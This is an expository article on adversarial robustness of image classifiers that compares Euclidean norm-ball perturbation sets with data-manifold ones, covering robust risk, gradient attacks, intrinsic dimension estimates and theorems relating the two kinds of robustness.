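# Euclidean balls and data manifolds as perturbation sets for adversarial robustness

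## What adversarial robustness is, and the two ways to bound a perturbation

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. It is adversarially robust if it still gives the right label after someone deliberately alters the input to cause a mistake. No classifier can withstand every alteration, since an unrestricted adversary could replace the photograph with a different one. A claim of robustness must therefore specify the perturbation set, which is the set of altered inputs the adversary may choose from. A common choice is every input within a fixed straight-line distance of the original. The main alternative is to allow only inputs that could occur in reality and that still deserve the same label.

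The study of adversarial robustness grew out of work by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who made image classifiers mislabel pictures by adding changes that people could hardly see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they found each change by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures.

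The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They took a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and changed every number in it up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the altered photograph "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the error to many small changes adding up. For small changes to the input, a network's response is nearly a weighted sum of the pixel values. If each of n values moves by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the sum moves by ε times n times the average size of a weight. Here n is above a hundred thousand, so the sum can change a lot even though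 each step is invisible.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as an altered picture that looks identical to the original and whose difference from it, taken as a list of numbers, has a small length. People care whether the pictures look identical, while a computer can check the length of the difference. The dispute over perturbation sets is largely about how much these two conditions differ.

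### Robust risk, attacks and training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned robustness into a single quantity to minimise, the robust risk:

R(f) = E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its true label, f the classifier, and L a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. S(x) is the perturbation set around x. The inner maximum is the highest loss the adversary can cause by choosing an input from S(x), and the outer E averages that loss over the data. If S(x) contains only x, the formula reduces to the ordinary expected loss. Mądry and colleagues write the adversary's change as a difference δ added to x. The set of allowed differences is the same for every input with a ball but can vary between inputs with a data manifold, so S(x) is the safer notation.

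The usual way to search for the worst member of S(x) is a projected gradient attack. It starts at a random point of S(x) and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. It takes a small step in that direction, projects back to the nearest point in S(x) if the step went outside, and repeats. The panda example needed only one step, while *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) used 40 steps from each of five starting points. The attack may miss the true maximum because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. That is good evidence that an attack with restarts misses little, but as Zhao (2026) stresses in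 the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Measured robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, can therefore be higher than the true robust accuracy but not lower. Proving that no member of S(x) fools the network requires a certificate, which is a proof for one input and one model.

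Adversarial training runs the same search during training. At each update, the procedure attacks the current network and adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs it finds, keeping their original labels. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step attack and cut the error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With many-step attacks, Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each update with a many-step attack requires many extra passes through the network, and they also found that the network has to be considerably larger. The choice of S(x) therefore determines both what the test measures and which altered inputs the network is trained on.

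### The Euclidean ball

The Euclidean ball, or ℓ2 ball, of radius ε around x contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖x′ − x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate differences. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every x′ in which no coordinate differs from x by more than ε. For pixel values from 0 to 1, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives reference radii of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, and 3.0 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

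These budgets are small. A CIFAR-10 image is 32×32 pixels in three colours, so its ambient dimension, the number of coordinates, is 3,072. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly changes each coordinate by 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps. The same budget applied to a single coordinate changes it by half the full range, far more than the 8/255 that the ℓ∞ ball allows. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball, however, lie 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, from the centre in ℓ2 distance, so neither ball contains the other. For the panda, at the common size of 224×224 pixels, changing each of the 150,528 coordinates by one brightness step gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, well inside the ImageNet radius.

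The ball's popularity has good practical grounds. It needs no model of the data: anybody can write down the ball around a photograph of a panda without knowing what a panda is, or what else a camera might have recorded. Projection onto it takes one line of algebra,

P(x′) = x + (x′ − x) · min(1, ε / ‖x′ − x‖),

which shortens the change if it is too long and otherwise leaves it alone. (Attacks on images also clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.) And since the definition is the same for every task, results from different laboratories are comparable. Even the two ℓ2 reference radii agree better than they look, since 3.0 spread over ImageNet's 150,528 coordinates is again about two brightness steps each.

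RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, scores each model at one radius, but a model that leads at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can trail at larger radii. When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

A more basic worry is that the norm ball does not fully reflect perceptual similarity. Mądry and colleagues meant the perturbation set S to capture such similarity, and they called richer notions of it an important direction for research. Zhao calls the norm ball a threat model, a statement of what the adversary may do, and says it is not a complete theory of what looks alike. People do not judge similarity by ℓ2 distance, and a small calculation shows how large the mismatch can be.

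A grey 32×32 image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately 0 and 1, looks the same to a viewer after it is shifted sideways by one pixel with wraparound. But the shift changes all 1,024 pixels by 1, so the ℓ2 distance between the two images is √1,024 = 32, which is 64 times the usual radius of 0.5. This is the greatest ℓ2 distance possible between two grey images of that size, and the ℓ∞ distance of 1 is also the maximum. Any ball around the original that is large enough to contain the shifted image therefore contains every other grey image of that size. Stripes this fine are an extreme case, and a one-pixel shift moves a smooth picture a much smaller distance.

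### The data manifold

The alternative perturbation set is based on the data. Most settings of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and the ones that look like photographs are rare and strongly patterned. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) states the manifold hypothesis, which holds that data such as images lie on unknown low-dimensional submanifolds of the space of all possible inputs. A manifold here is a smooth, possibly curved set, like a sheet of paper in a room. The sheet's intrinsic dimension is 2, because a point on it can move in two independent directions, and the ambient dimension is 3, the dimension of the room. The difference, here 1, is the codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead off the sheet.

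Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial for natural images but repeat two observations from earlier work that support it. Pixels drawn at random almost never form a meaningful image, and each real image has close neighbours reachable by small changes in brightness or contrast. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) loosens the hypothesis by replacing the single manifold with several separate pieces, which may differ in dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) surveys that evidence and says that images of one class seem to share a connected piece, while different classes lie on disconnected ones. "The data manifold" is best read as shorthand for such a collection of pieces.

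Researchers can't measure the dimension directly, so they estimate it from samples. The older methods count neighbours. On a d-dimensional sheet, the number of data points within distance r of a given point grows like r to the power d, so doubling the radius multiplies the count by 2^d. Pope and colleagues inverted this relation, using the distances from each image to its 3 to 20 nearest neighbours, and estimated a dimension of 7 to 13 for MNIST and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs using a network that turns random numbers into images, with only ten of those numbers free to vary, and the estimates settled around ten.

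A dimension of ten is easy to estimate. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) drew artificial images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, and the neighbour-based method returned between 34 and 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Near the manifold, such a model removes noise in a direction that points almost straight back to it. They collected many of these directions around one image, counted the independent ones to estimate the codimension, and subtracted that from the ambient dimension. This gave 100 and 98 on the artificial images. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, roughly ten times the neighbour-based figures. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used nearly the same method and found 66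 to 120.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) compared neighbour-based methods with local principal component analysis, which fits a flat sheet to each neighbourhood. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) matched the distances and angles between neighbouring images to those in simulated samples of known dimension.

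| Source | Method | MNIST (784 coordinates) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | neighbour distances | 7–13 | 13–26 |
| Haldar and colleagues | neighbour distances | 13–15 | 28–32 |
| Haldar and colleagues | local principal components | 38 | 9 |
| Huang and colleagues | calibrated distances and angles | 14–20 (digits 7 and 3) | 16–34 (birds and cats) |
| Stanczuk and colleagues | diffusion model | 66–152, by digit | no estimate |
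| *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* | diffusion model | 66–120, by digit | no estimate |

The methods also differ on which dataset has the lower intrinsic dimension, since local principal component analysis gives a lower estimate for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. For the digit 1 alone, estimates from the eight methods in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) range from about 8 to 85. Some of the spread arises because neighbour-based methods give low estimates when the dimension is high and samples are few, since the nearest neighbours are then far away. Noise raises estimates. Stanczuk and colleagues report the largest value found over many starting images, which also biases their figures upward, although networks trained to compress MNIST images did stop improving much at about the code length predicted by the group's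 estimate. These methods probably can't support an exact figure for either dataset.

It is clearer that the codimension is high. Even if the digit 9 has dimension 152, 632 of MNIST's 784 directions point off its manifold. For CIFAR-10, every estimate in the table puts more than 3,000 of the 3,072 directions off the manifold.

Because the manifold has so few dimensions, nearly all of the ball's volume lies off it. A random vector of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions has squared coordinates that sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/3,072. If we rotate the axes so that the first 20 lie along a 20-dimensional manifold at x, then on average 20/3,072 of the squared length, or 0.65%, lies along the manifold. The square root of that, about 8%, is the share of the length. A random change of length 0.5 therefore moves the image about 0.04 along the manifold and 0.498 away from it. With 34 dimensions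 the share rises only to 10.5%. For MNIST the share depends much more on which estimate of the manifold's dimension is used. An estimate of 13 dimensions out of 784 gives 13%, and an estimate of 152 gives 44%. These figures are for random directions, whereas an attack follows the gradient.

The balls of radius ε around every point of the manifold together form the tube, the set of all points within distance ε of the manifold. Ball robustness at every possible data point means classifying every point in the tube correctly. This is possible only if different classes lie more than 2ε apart, because otherwise some point falls into the balls of two classes and would need two labels.

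### Three sets that share the name "on-manifold"

Adversaries who must stay on the data manifold could still differ considerably in how much freedom they have, and papers use the same word for at least three different perturbation sets.

The smallest set contains every real input within ℓ2 distance ε of x, so it is the intersection of the manifold with a ball. Haldar and colleagues compare attacks within this set with attacks of limited length that leave the manifold. The set is part of the ordinary ball, so a model that is robust on the ball is also robust on the set, provided the labels agree.

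The latent ball limits how far the adversary may change the latent code of x, a short list of numbers that a function called a decoder turns into an image on or near the manifold. Stutz and colleagues let each number in the code change by up to 0.3. For images they had built themselves, the code held quantities such as rotation, shift and scale. For real images, they had to train the decoder, and each code had ten numbers. A small change in the code can change the pixels a lot, so a latent ball may include images far outside any usual ℓ2 ball. How far outside depends on the decoder, so two papers that use the same latent radius with different decoders have tested different sets of perturbations.

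The third set is the whole class manifold, which contains every real input that shares the true label y of x, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The formal definition in Stutz and colleagues is of this type, although their attacks search only a latent ball. It defines an on-manifold adversarial example for x as any altered version that the classifier gets wrong and whose most probable label under the true data distribution is still y. With no size limit, all pictures of a panda have the same perturbation set, so a single misclassified panda picture is an adversarial example for all of them. Robust accuracy for the class is then either 100% or 0%, and perfect robustness means never misclassifying a real panda picture.

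The stripes show how much the three differ. Let the manifold consist of the pattern at every sideways shift, with fractional shifts drawn by blending neighbouring pixels. A shift by a fraction t of a pixel changes every pixel by t and moves the image a distance of 32t. Inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, the adversary can therefore shift the pattern along the manifold by at most 1/64 of a pixel, which is too small to see or worry about. If the latent code is the shift, a latent ball with a radius of one pixel includes the full one-pixel shift, at distance 32. The class manifold includes every shift, and if the label is just "stripes", it also includes stripes of other widths and angles.

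All three sets also need a rule that the true label stays the same. The whole manifold contains every class, so without this rule any picture of a gibbon would count as a successful attack on a panda. Inside a latent ball, small changes to the code can gradually turn an image into one of another class. Stutz and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 5 whose code an adversary changes until the image really is a 6. A classifier that outputs "6" is then right, and its output shouldn't be scored as an error. Even the intersection of the manifold with a small ball can include images from another class where two classes are close together. The ordinary ball rests on the same assumption, but this usually goes unmentioned because few changes within a radius of 0.5 could turn one object into another.

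Researchers apply the rule differently. Haldar and colleagues call a change "on-manifold" only if it pushes an input towards the boundary a human would draw between classes, so that even a perfect human judge is prone to relabel the result. Stutz and colleagues exclude any input whose true label has changed, so many of Haldar and colleagues' on-manifold attacks would not meet their definition. The two papers can therefore report different on-manifold robustness for the same network and both be correct.

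The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can compute the true label of a new image. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each class, so that every image from the decoder for 5s counts as a 5. A single continuous decoder for all classes would turn a connected set of codes into a connected set of images. If the classes are disconnected from one another, it would have to fill the gaps between them with images that belong to no class. Separate decoders don't have to fill those gaps, but they are still approximations. Stutz and colleagues concede that theirs sometimes produced images that were not strictly on the true manifold, including a misshapen letter A.

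## Theorems on what robustness in one set implies about the other

Some relations between the perturbation sets follow from inclusion alone. The ball of radius ε around a photograph contains every real input within distance ε of it, so ball robustness implies robustness to on-manifold changes of length ε or less, provided the labels agree. If the ball contains a real input of another class, a ball-robust classifier must misclassify that input. Ball robustness implies nothing about longer changes. For example, a classifier could be robust on the ball of radius 0.5 around the striped image and still fail after a sideways shift of half a pixel.

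### Latent balls and the stretch of the decoder

Comparing a latent ball with a Euclidean ball requires a bound on how far the decoder can stretch distances. A decoder g is L-Lipschitz if ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for every pair of codes z and z′. Every code within η of z then decodes to an image within Lη of g(z), so robustness over the Euclidean ball of radius Lη around g(z) implies robustness over the latent ball of radius η around z.

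A suitable L comes from the decoder's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) limits the size of the Jacobian to A and adds up the movement of the image along a path between two codes. The resulting curve of images is at most A times as long as the path of codes. The straight-line distance between the two end images is at most the length of this curve, so L = A works.

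If L is large, the implication is true but useless. For the stripes, with the shift in pixels as the code, L is 32. A Euclidean ball of radius 32 contains every 32×32 grey image, so only a classifier that gives them all the same label is robust there.

The reverse implication needs more than a lower bound on the Jacobian. Such a bound ensures that the curve of images between distant codes is long, but the curve may still bend back on itself, like a rolled-up sheet. Two images can then be close in pixel space while their codes are far apart, so a latent ball around one code would not include the other image.

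This cannot happen on a flat manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) analyses a linear decoder and writes points on the manifold near x as x + UΔz, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. The latent change Δz and the image change UΔz therefore have the same length, so the latent ball of radius η maps exactly onto the part of the manifold within distance η of x.

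### A line segment on which the two kinds of robustness come apart

In this example, the data are spread evenly along the horizontal segment from (0, 0) to (10, 0) in the plane, and all have the same true label. The code of a point is its position along the segment. An "end-error" classifier labels a point correctly if its first coordinate is below 9 and incorrectly otherwise. A "thin-strip" classifier labels a point correctly if it is less than 0.1 from the segment and incorrectly otherwise. The table gives the share of data points at which each classifier is robust.

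| Perturbation set | End-error classifier | Thin-strip classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball of radius 1 | 80% | 0% |
| Points of the segment within distance 1 | 80% | 100% |
| Points of the segment within distance 5 (a latent ball) | 40% | 100% |
| The whole segment | 0% | 100% |

The end-error classifier is correct throughout the ball of radius 1 around position 5, but it makes an error when the point moves along the segment to 9.5. The thin-strip classifier is correct on the whole segment, but moving any point on the segment straight up by 0.1 causes an error. Trained networks often resemble the thin-strip classifier because their training data constrain them very little in directions off the manifold.

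The end-error classifier can fail only because its ball robustness is incomplete. A classifier that was ball robust at every point of the manifold would also be correct at every point, because each ball contains its centre. No on-manifold change that keeps the label could then fool it, however long. But a finite test set can't establish 100% ball robustness, and a small region of errors is enough to bring the last row of the table down to zero.

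### The factor of two

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a decoder g produces all the data. For an image x = g(z), they define two distances in pixel space. The in-distribution robustness r_in(x) is the distance from x to the nearest image produced by g that the classifier f labels differently. The unconstrained robustness r_unc(x) is the distance from x to the nearest point that f labels differently, whether or not g can produce it, so r_unc(x) never exceeds r_in(x). It can be far smaller, as with the thin-strip classifier, for which r_unc is 0.1 everywhere and r_in is infinite.

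Fawzi and colleagues show that a simple change to the classifier closes most of this gap. Let the new classifier f̃ first find the manifold point p nearest to its input x′, and then return f(p). On the manifold f̃ agrees with f, so its accuracy and its r_in stay the same. Off the manifold it satisfies

r_unc(x) ≥ ½ r_in(x).

To prove this, suppose that x lies on the manifold and that f̃ gives a different label to some x′ at distance s from x. Let p be the manifold point nearest to x′. Because x is itself on the manifold, p is at least as close to x′ as x is, so ‖x′ − p‖ ≤ s. The triangle inequality then gives

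‖x − p‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − p‖ ≤ 2s.

But f(p) is the label that f̃ gave to x′, which differs from f(x). So p is an on-manifold point with a different label, and its distance from x is at least r_in(x). Hence 2s ≥ r_in(x).

No other construction can improve on the factor of two in general. If two real images with different labels are a distance r apart, their midpoint is r/2 from each, and any label a classifier gives the midpoint will differ from the label of at least one of them.

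Projection completely fixes the thin-strip classifier, because every point above or below the segment then gets the label of a point on it. It doesn't help the end-error classifier, whose errors are on the segment.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the projection is exact. The decoder must produce precisely the real images, and the search must find the best of all possible codes, even though it may have many local minima. The decoder need not be perfect for a weaker guarantee to hold. If a real image lies a distance δ from the decoder's nearest image x₀, the same argument gives r_unc ≥ ½ r_in(x₀) − δ, so the guarantee disappears once δ reaches half of r_in(x₀). Practical defences also have to use an approximate search.

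Fawzi and colleagues measured both distances for networks trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-10. Their decoder was a generative network with 100 numbers in its code. Each distance below is the 25th percentile across images, given as a percentage of the typical length of an image vector.

| Data | Network | r_in | r_unc | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet, two layers | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
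| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.8 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4.2 |

Every ratio is above 2, so exact projection would have improved the unconstrained robustness of all six networks. The paper suggests that the ratio approaches 2 as the classifier becomes more complex. The SVHN figures fit that, but on CIFAR-10 the ratio is larger for the more accurate Wide ResNet than for VGG. Adversarial training made more difference there, raising r_unc tenfold but r_in by only 40%. The decoder would also have to be very accurate on CIFAR-10, because r_in is below 1% of the length of an image. A decoder that missed real images by even half a percent of that length would leave no guarantee for that quarter of the data.

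### An upper limit when the decoder is smooth

The same paper proves that r_in cannot be large for any classifier if the data have a certain form. The codes must follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, the decoder must produce the data exactly and be L-Lipschitz, and the classifier must not give any one label to more than half of the data. Then

P( r_in(x) ≤ η ) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp( −η² / (2L²) ).

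Setting η = 2L gives a probability of at least 83%. The limit applies to r_unc as well, since r_unc is never larger.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives a lower bound on the probability of a set of codes after it is expanded to include every code within distance t. If the original set has probability at least one half, the expanded set has probability at least Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and Φ(2) is 97.7%. For any given label, the codes that receive a different label have total probability at least one half. Most codes therefore lie within 2 units of a code with a different label, and the decoder maps codes that close together to images at most 2L apart in pixel space.

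Whether 2L is small depends on d, the number of entries in the code. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images to a typical length of about √d. With L = 1, a change of length 2L is then about 20% of an image's length when d = 100, and 2% when d = 10,000.

The theorem concerns changed predictions, which need not be errors. Its limit applies even to a perfect classifier, for which the nearest real image with a different label does belong to another class. Stutz and colleagues exclude any input whose true label has changed, so that image is not an adversarial example under their definition. The theorem therefore limits how far apart the classes can lie, and so the radius at which ball robustness is possible, but it doesn't limit on-manifold robustness in their sense. Fawzi and colleagues also apply the result to people, concluding that either small changes can fool human viewers or a smooth decoder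 with a high-dimensional code is a poor model of natural images.

The second possibility seems more likely, since different classes seem to lie on disconnected pieces and a continuous decoder can't leave gaps between them. The general form of the theorem replaces L with a function that allows for jumps, but then gives no useful limit on distances smaller than a jump. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) gives each class its own decoder, so no path of codes leads from one class to another.

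With separate decoders, the isoperimetric inequality still limits where errors can lie within a class. If a classifier errs on 1% of a class's codes, at least 37% of the codes lie within 2 units of an error, and at least 75% lie within 3 units. If it makes no errors, the inequality gives no bound. This version does apply to label-preserving changes inside a latent ball, and it shows that a small error rate on real inputs can leave much of a class vulnerable to such changes.

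Fawzi and colleagues also allow for an imperfect decoder. Let δ be the smallest average distance achievable by pairing real images with generated ones. With two equally likely labels, the average r_unc over real images is at most 0.80L + δ. The result covers only r_unc, since a real image may lie outside the decoder's range.

The measured networks are much less robust than these limits require. For SVHN, the theorem predicts that a quarter of images have an r_in of at most 36% of their typical length, but the measured figure was about 3%. For CIFAR-10, the prediction was 10% and the measurements were below 1%. When the paper compared distances between codes, without the decoder, the prediction for SVHN was only about two and a half times the measured value. Much of the gap therefore comes from the bound on how much the decoder stretches distances.

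### Splitting ball risk by direction

The factor of two applies to a specially built classifier. For an arbitrary one, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, split the errors in the ball according to where they lie relative to the manifold. With two classes, the terms are:

- R_adv(ε), the adversarial risk: the share of data points with an error somewhere in the ball of radius ε.
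- R_std, the standard risk: the share that the classifier gets wrong without any change.
- R_nor(ε), the normal risk: the share with an error within ε in a direction perpendicular to the manifold.
- R_in(2ε), the in-manifold risk: the share with an error at some manifold point within 2ε.
- NNR(ε), the nearby-normal risk: the share with none of these errors, but with a manifold point within 2ε that has a perpendicular error.

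The theorem states that

R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + NNR(ε).

The theorem requires a bounded, smooth manifold and a classifier whose score varies continuously and whose decision boundary has no thickness. The tube's radius ε must also be small enough that every point in the tube has exactly one nearest point on the manifold. For a circle of radius 1, this means ε < 1, because the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. A tightly folded manifold requires a much smaller radius, and the permitted radius for natural images is unknown.

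The proof splits into cases according to where a misclassified point x′ lies in the ball around x. If x′ is x, the error contributes to standard risk. If x′ lies in a normal direction from the manifold at x, the error contributes to normal risk. Otherwise, the proof projects x′ to its nearest manifold point x″, which is within 2ε of x by the same triangle inequality as before. If the classifier errs at x″, x contributes to in-manifold risk. If it is correct at x″, the error at x′ lies in a normal direction from x″, so x contributes to nearby-normal risk.

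Zhang and colleagues show that the last term can account for almost all of the risk. Their example is again a segment in a plane, this time of length 1 and with a single label. Above and below most of the segment, the classifier is correct up to a distance of 1. At n evenly spaced slots, each of width 1/n², it is correct only up to a distance of ε/2. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the slots take up 1% of the segment, so the normal risk is 1%. The standard and in-manifold risks are zero. But every data point is within about 0.005 of a slot, so an adversary can move slightly sideways and then up by just over 0.05, which is well within the limit of 0.1. The adversarial risk is therefore 100%, and the nearby-normal risk accounts for the other 99%. The two sides of the inequality are equal here, so the bound is tight.

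An evaluation that separately tested changes along the manifold and perpendicular to it would thus find this classifier 99% robust, even though an adversary who combined the two could fool it everywhere.

If the normal risk is exactly zero, the nearby-normal risk is zero as well, and the bound shortens to

R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_in(2ε).

The reason is that, by continuity, a perpendicular error at one manifold point implies perpendicular errors at all points in a small patch around it. If the data reach every patch, the normal risk is then above zero. A classifier that projects its inputs exactly onto the manifold has no normal risk beyond its standard errors, and the short bound then restates the factor of two. The slots example shows that a normal risk of 1% is not close enough to zero.

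Zhang and colleagues checked the inequality with small networks on a circle and on a flat square. On the circle, the label changed at the top and the bottom. A network trained on perpendicular changes had no measured normal risk at ε = 0.1. Its adversarial risk was 7.1%, and the bound was 16.5%, most of which was the measured in-manifold risk of 13.3%. However, in-manifold risk counts any prediction other than the original label as an error, even where the true label has changed. On this circle, a perfect classifier would have an in-manifold risk of about 13% and an adversarial risk of about 6%. The experiment confirms the inequality, but the figures mostly reflect how much of the circle is close to a true class boundary.

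*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) instead splits robust risk into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. It bounds the off-manifold part by ρ times the largest possible loss, where ρ is the probability that data fall in off-manifold regions, and then treats ρ as negligible. But an adversary doesn't draw inputs from the data distribution. On the segment, ρ is zero, yet the thin-strip classifier still fails on the ball around every point. The argument works only if the adversary is limited to inputs the data distribution could produce, and that restriction already replaces the ball with an on-manifold perturbation set.

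### Where vulnerability is measured and where the adversary may go

So far, replacing the ball with the manifold has sometimes changed one part of the problem and sometimes several. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) specifies each part separately. A reference manifold and a probability distribution on it determine the starting points and their weights. A "perturbation gauge" p measures the size of a move from one point to another, and can be Euclidean distance, perceptual distance, or the effort of editing a latent code. A set of admissible paths determines how the adversary may move. These paths start on the manifold and may leave it unless one chooses to forbid this.

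From these ingredients Huang defines the escape energy of a data point x:

φ(x) = the lowest cost p(x, x′) over all admissible paths from x, where x′ is the point at which the path first reaches the decision boundary.

The vulnerable mass at budget δ is the share of the data with φ(x) ≤ δ. With Euclidean cost and unrestricted paths, this is the share of points that fail the ordinary ball test. So the ball test already uses the data manifold, because it starts from real images, and only the altered inputs can lie off the manifold.

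The four perturbation sets combine these choices differently:

| Perturbation set | Cost | Where altered inputs may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball | distance in pixel space | anywhere |
| Manifold within a ball | distance in pixel space | on the manifold |
| Latent ball | distance between codes | in the decoder's range |
| Class manifold | none | on the manifold, with the same true label |

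The factor of two relates the first two rows, which use the same distance measure but permit different regions. Going from the Euclidean ball to a latent ball also changes the distance measure, so the comparison needs the conversion factor L, which was 32 for the stripes. Some useful combinations have no row. For example, one could limit the adversary by perceptual distance and still let altered inputs lie anywhere, which would admit large harmless changes without requiring a model of the data manifold. Choosing between the ball and the manifold therefore means choosing at least a distance measure and a permitted region.

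The starting manifold matters even when the adversary can leave it. Huang proves that, under regularity conditions, raising the budget from δ to δ + t adds vulnerable mass in proportion to t^γ, with γ = (m − d)/β. The intrinsic dimension of the manifold is m, the number of directions along it in which the escape energy is locally flat is d, and β describes how the energy rises in the other directions, with β = 1 for a linear rise. The ambient dimension doesn't appear in the exponent. In the ordinary case, d = m − 1 and β = 1, so the growth is linear. For the end-error classifier, each extra 0.1 of budget makes another 1% of the segment vulnerable. If the weakness spreads from a single point of a 20-dimensional manifold, the growth is proportional to t^20, so doubling a small increase in the budget multiplies the added mass by about a million.

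Huang also distinguishes whether a small adversarial perturbation exists from whether an attack can find it. An attack follows local information such as a gradient, which may point partly away from the shortest route. The theory bounds the perturbation of a successful attack by a multiple of φ(x), and the multiple grows as the attack's steps become less effective at reducing the perturbation still needed. This is one reason a failed attack does not prove robustness, whether on the manifold or in the ball.

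The paper contains no experiments, and its twelve assumptions leave out some simple cases. It assumes that every data point has an admissible escape of finite energy. An adversary confined to the segment has no escape from the thin-strip classifier, so the theory doesn't cover that case. If the adversary may leave the segment, the escape energy is 0.1 everywhere, so all the data become vulnerable at the same budget. The growth law excludes such a plateau.

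## Theory of why networks fail just off the data manifold

Ordinary training can produce classifiers that, like the thin-strip classifier, fail just off the manifold. A linear example shows how this happens.

### Unused coordinates in a linear classifier

Suppose that one coordinate of the input, s, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A further 2,500 coordinates are zero in every real input, like border pixels that are always black. The classifier gives s a weight of 1 and each unused coordinate a weight of 0.1, so its score is

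s + 0.1 · (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₂₅₀₀),

and the sign of the score is the predicted label. On real data the score equals s, so accuracy is perfect. An adversary who can change only s must move it by 1 to bring the score to zero. In the full space, the distance to a linear boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which here is

1 / √(1² + 2,500 × 0.1²) = 1/√26 ≈ 0.196.

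The shortest attack changes s by 0.038 and each unused coordinate by 0.0038. As in the panda example, many small changes add up, but here nearly all of them are in coordinates that carry no information.

Training does not remove the weights of 0.1. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the value of its input coordinate, so a weight whose coordinate is always zero keeps its random starting value. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) shows this for linear regression and finds similar untrainable parameters in ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero.

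D is the ambient dimension, d the intrinsic dimension and g = D − d the codimension. If the leftover weights stay at 0.1, the distance is 1/√(1 + 0.01g), which shrinks towards zero as g grows. But common initialisation schemes use smaller starting weights for higher-dimensional inputs, typically about 1/√D each, in which case the two norms behave differently.

| Unused coordinates | ℓ2 distance, weights of 0.1 | ℓ2 distance, weights of 1/√D | ℓ∞ distance, weights of 1/√D |
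|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.091 |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.010 |
| 150,000 | 0.026 | 0.71 | 0.0026 |

With the usual scaling, extra unused coordinates soon stop reducing the ℓ2 distance, while the ℓ∞ distance keeps falling.

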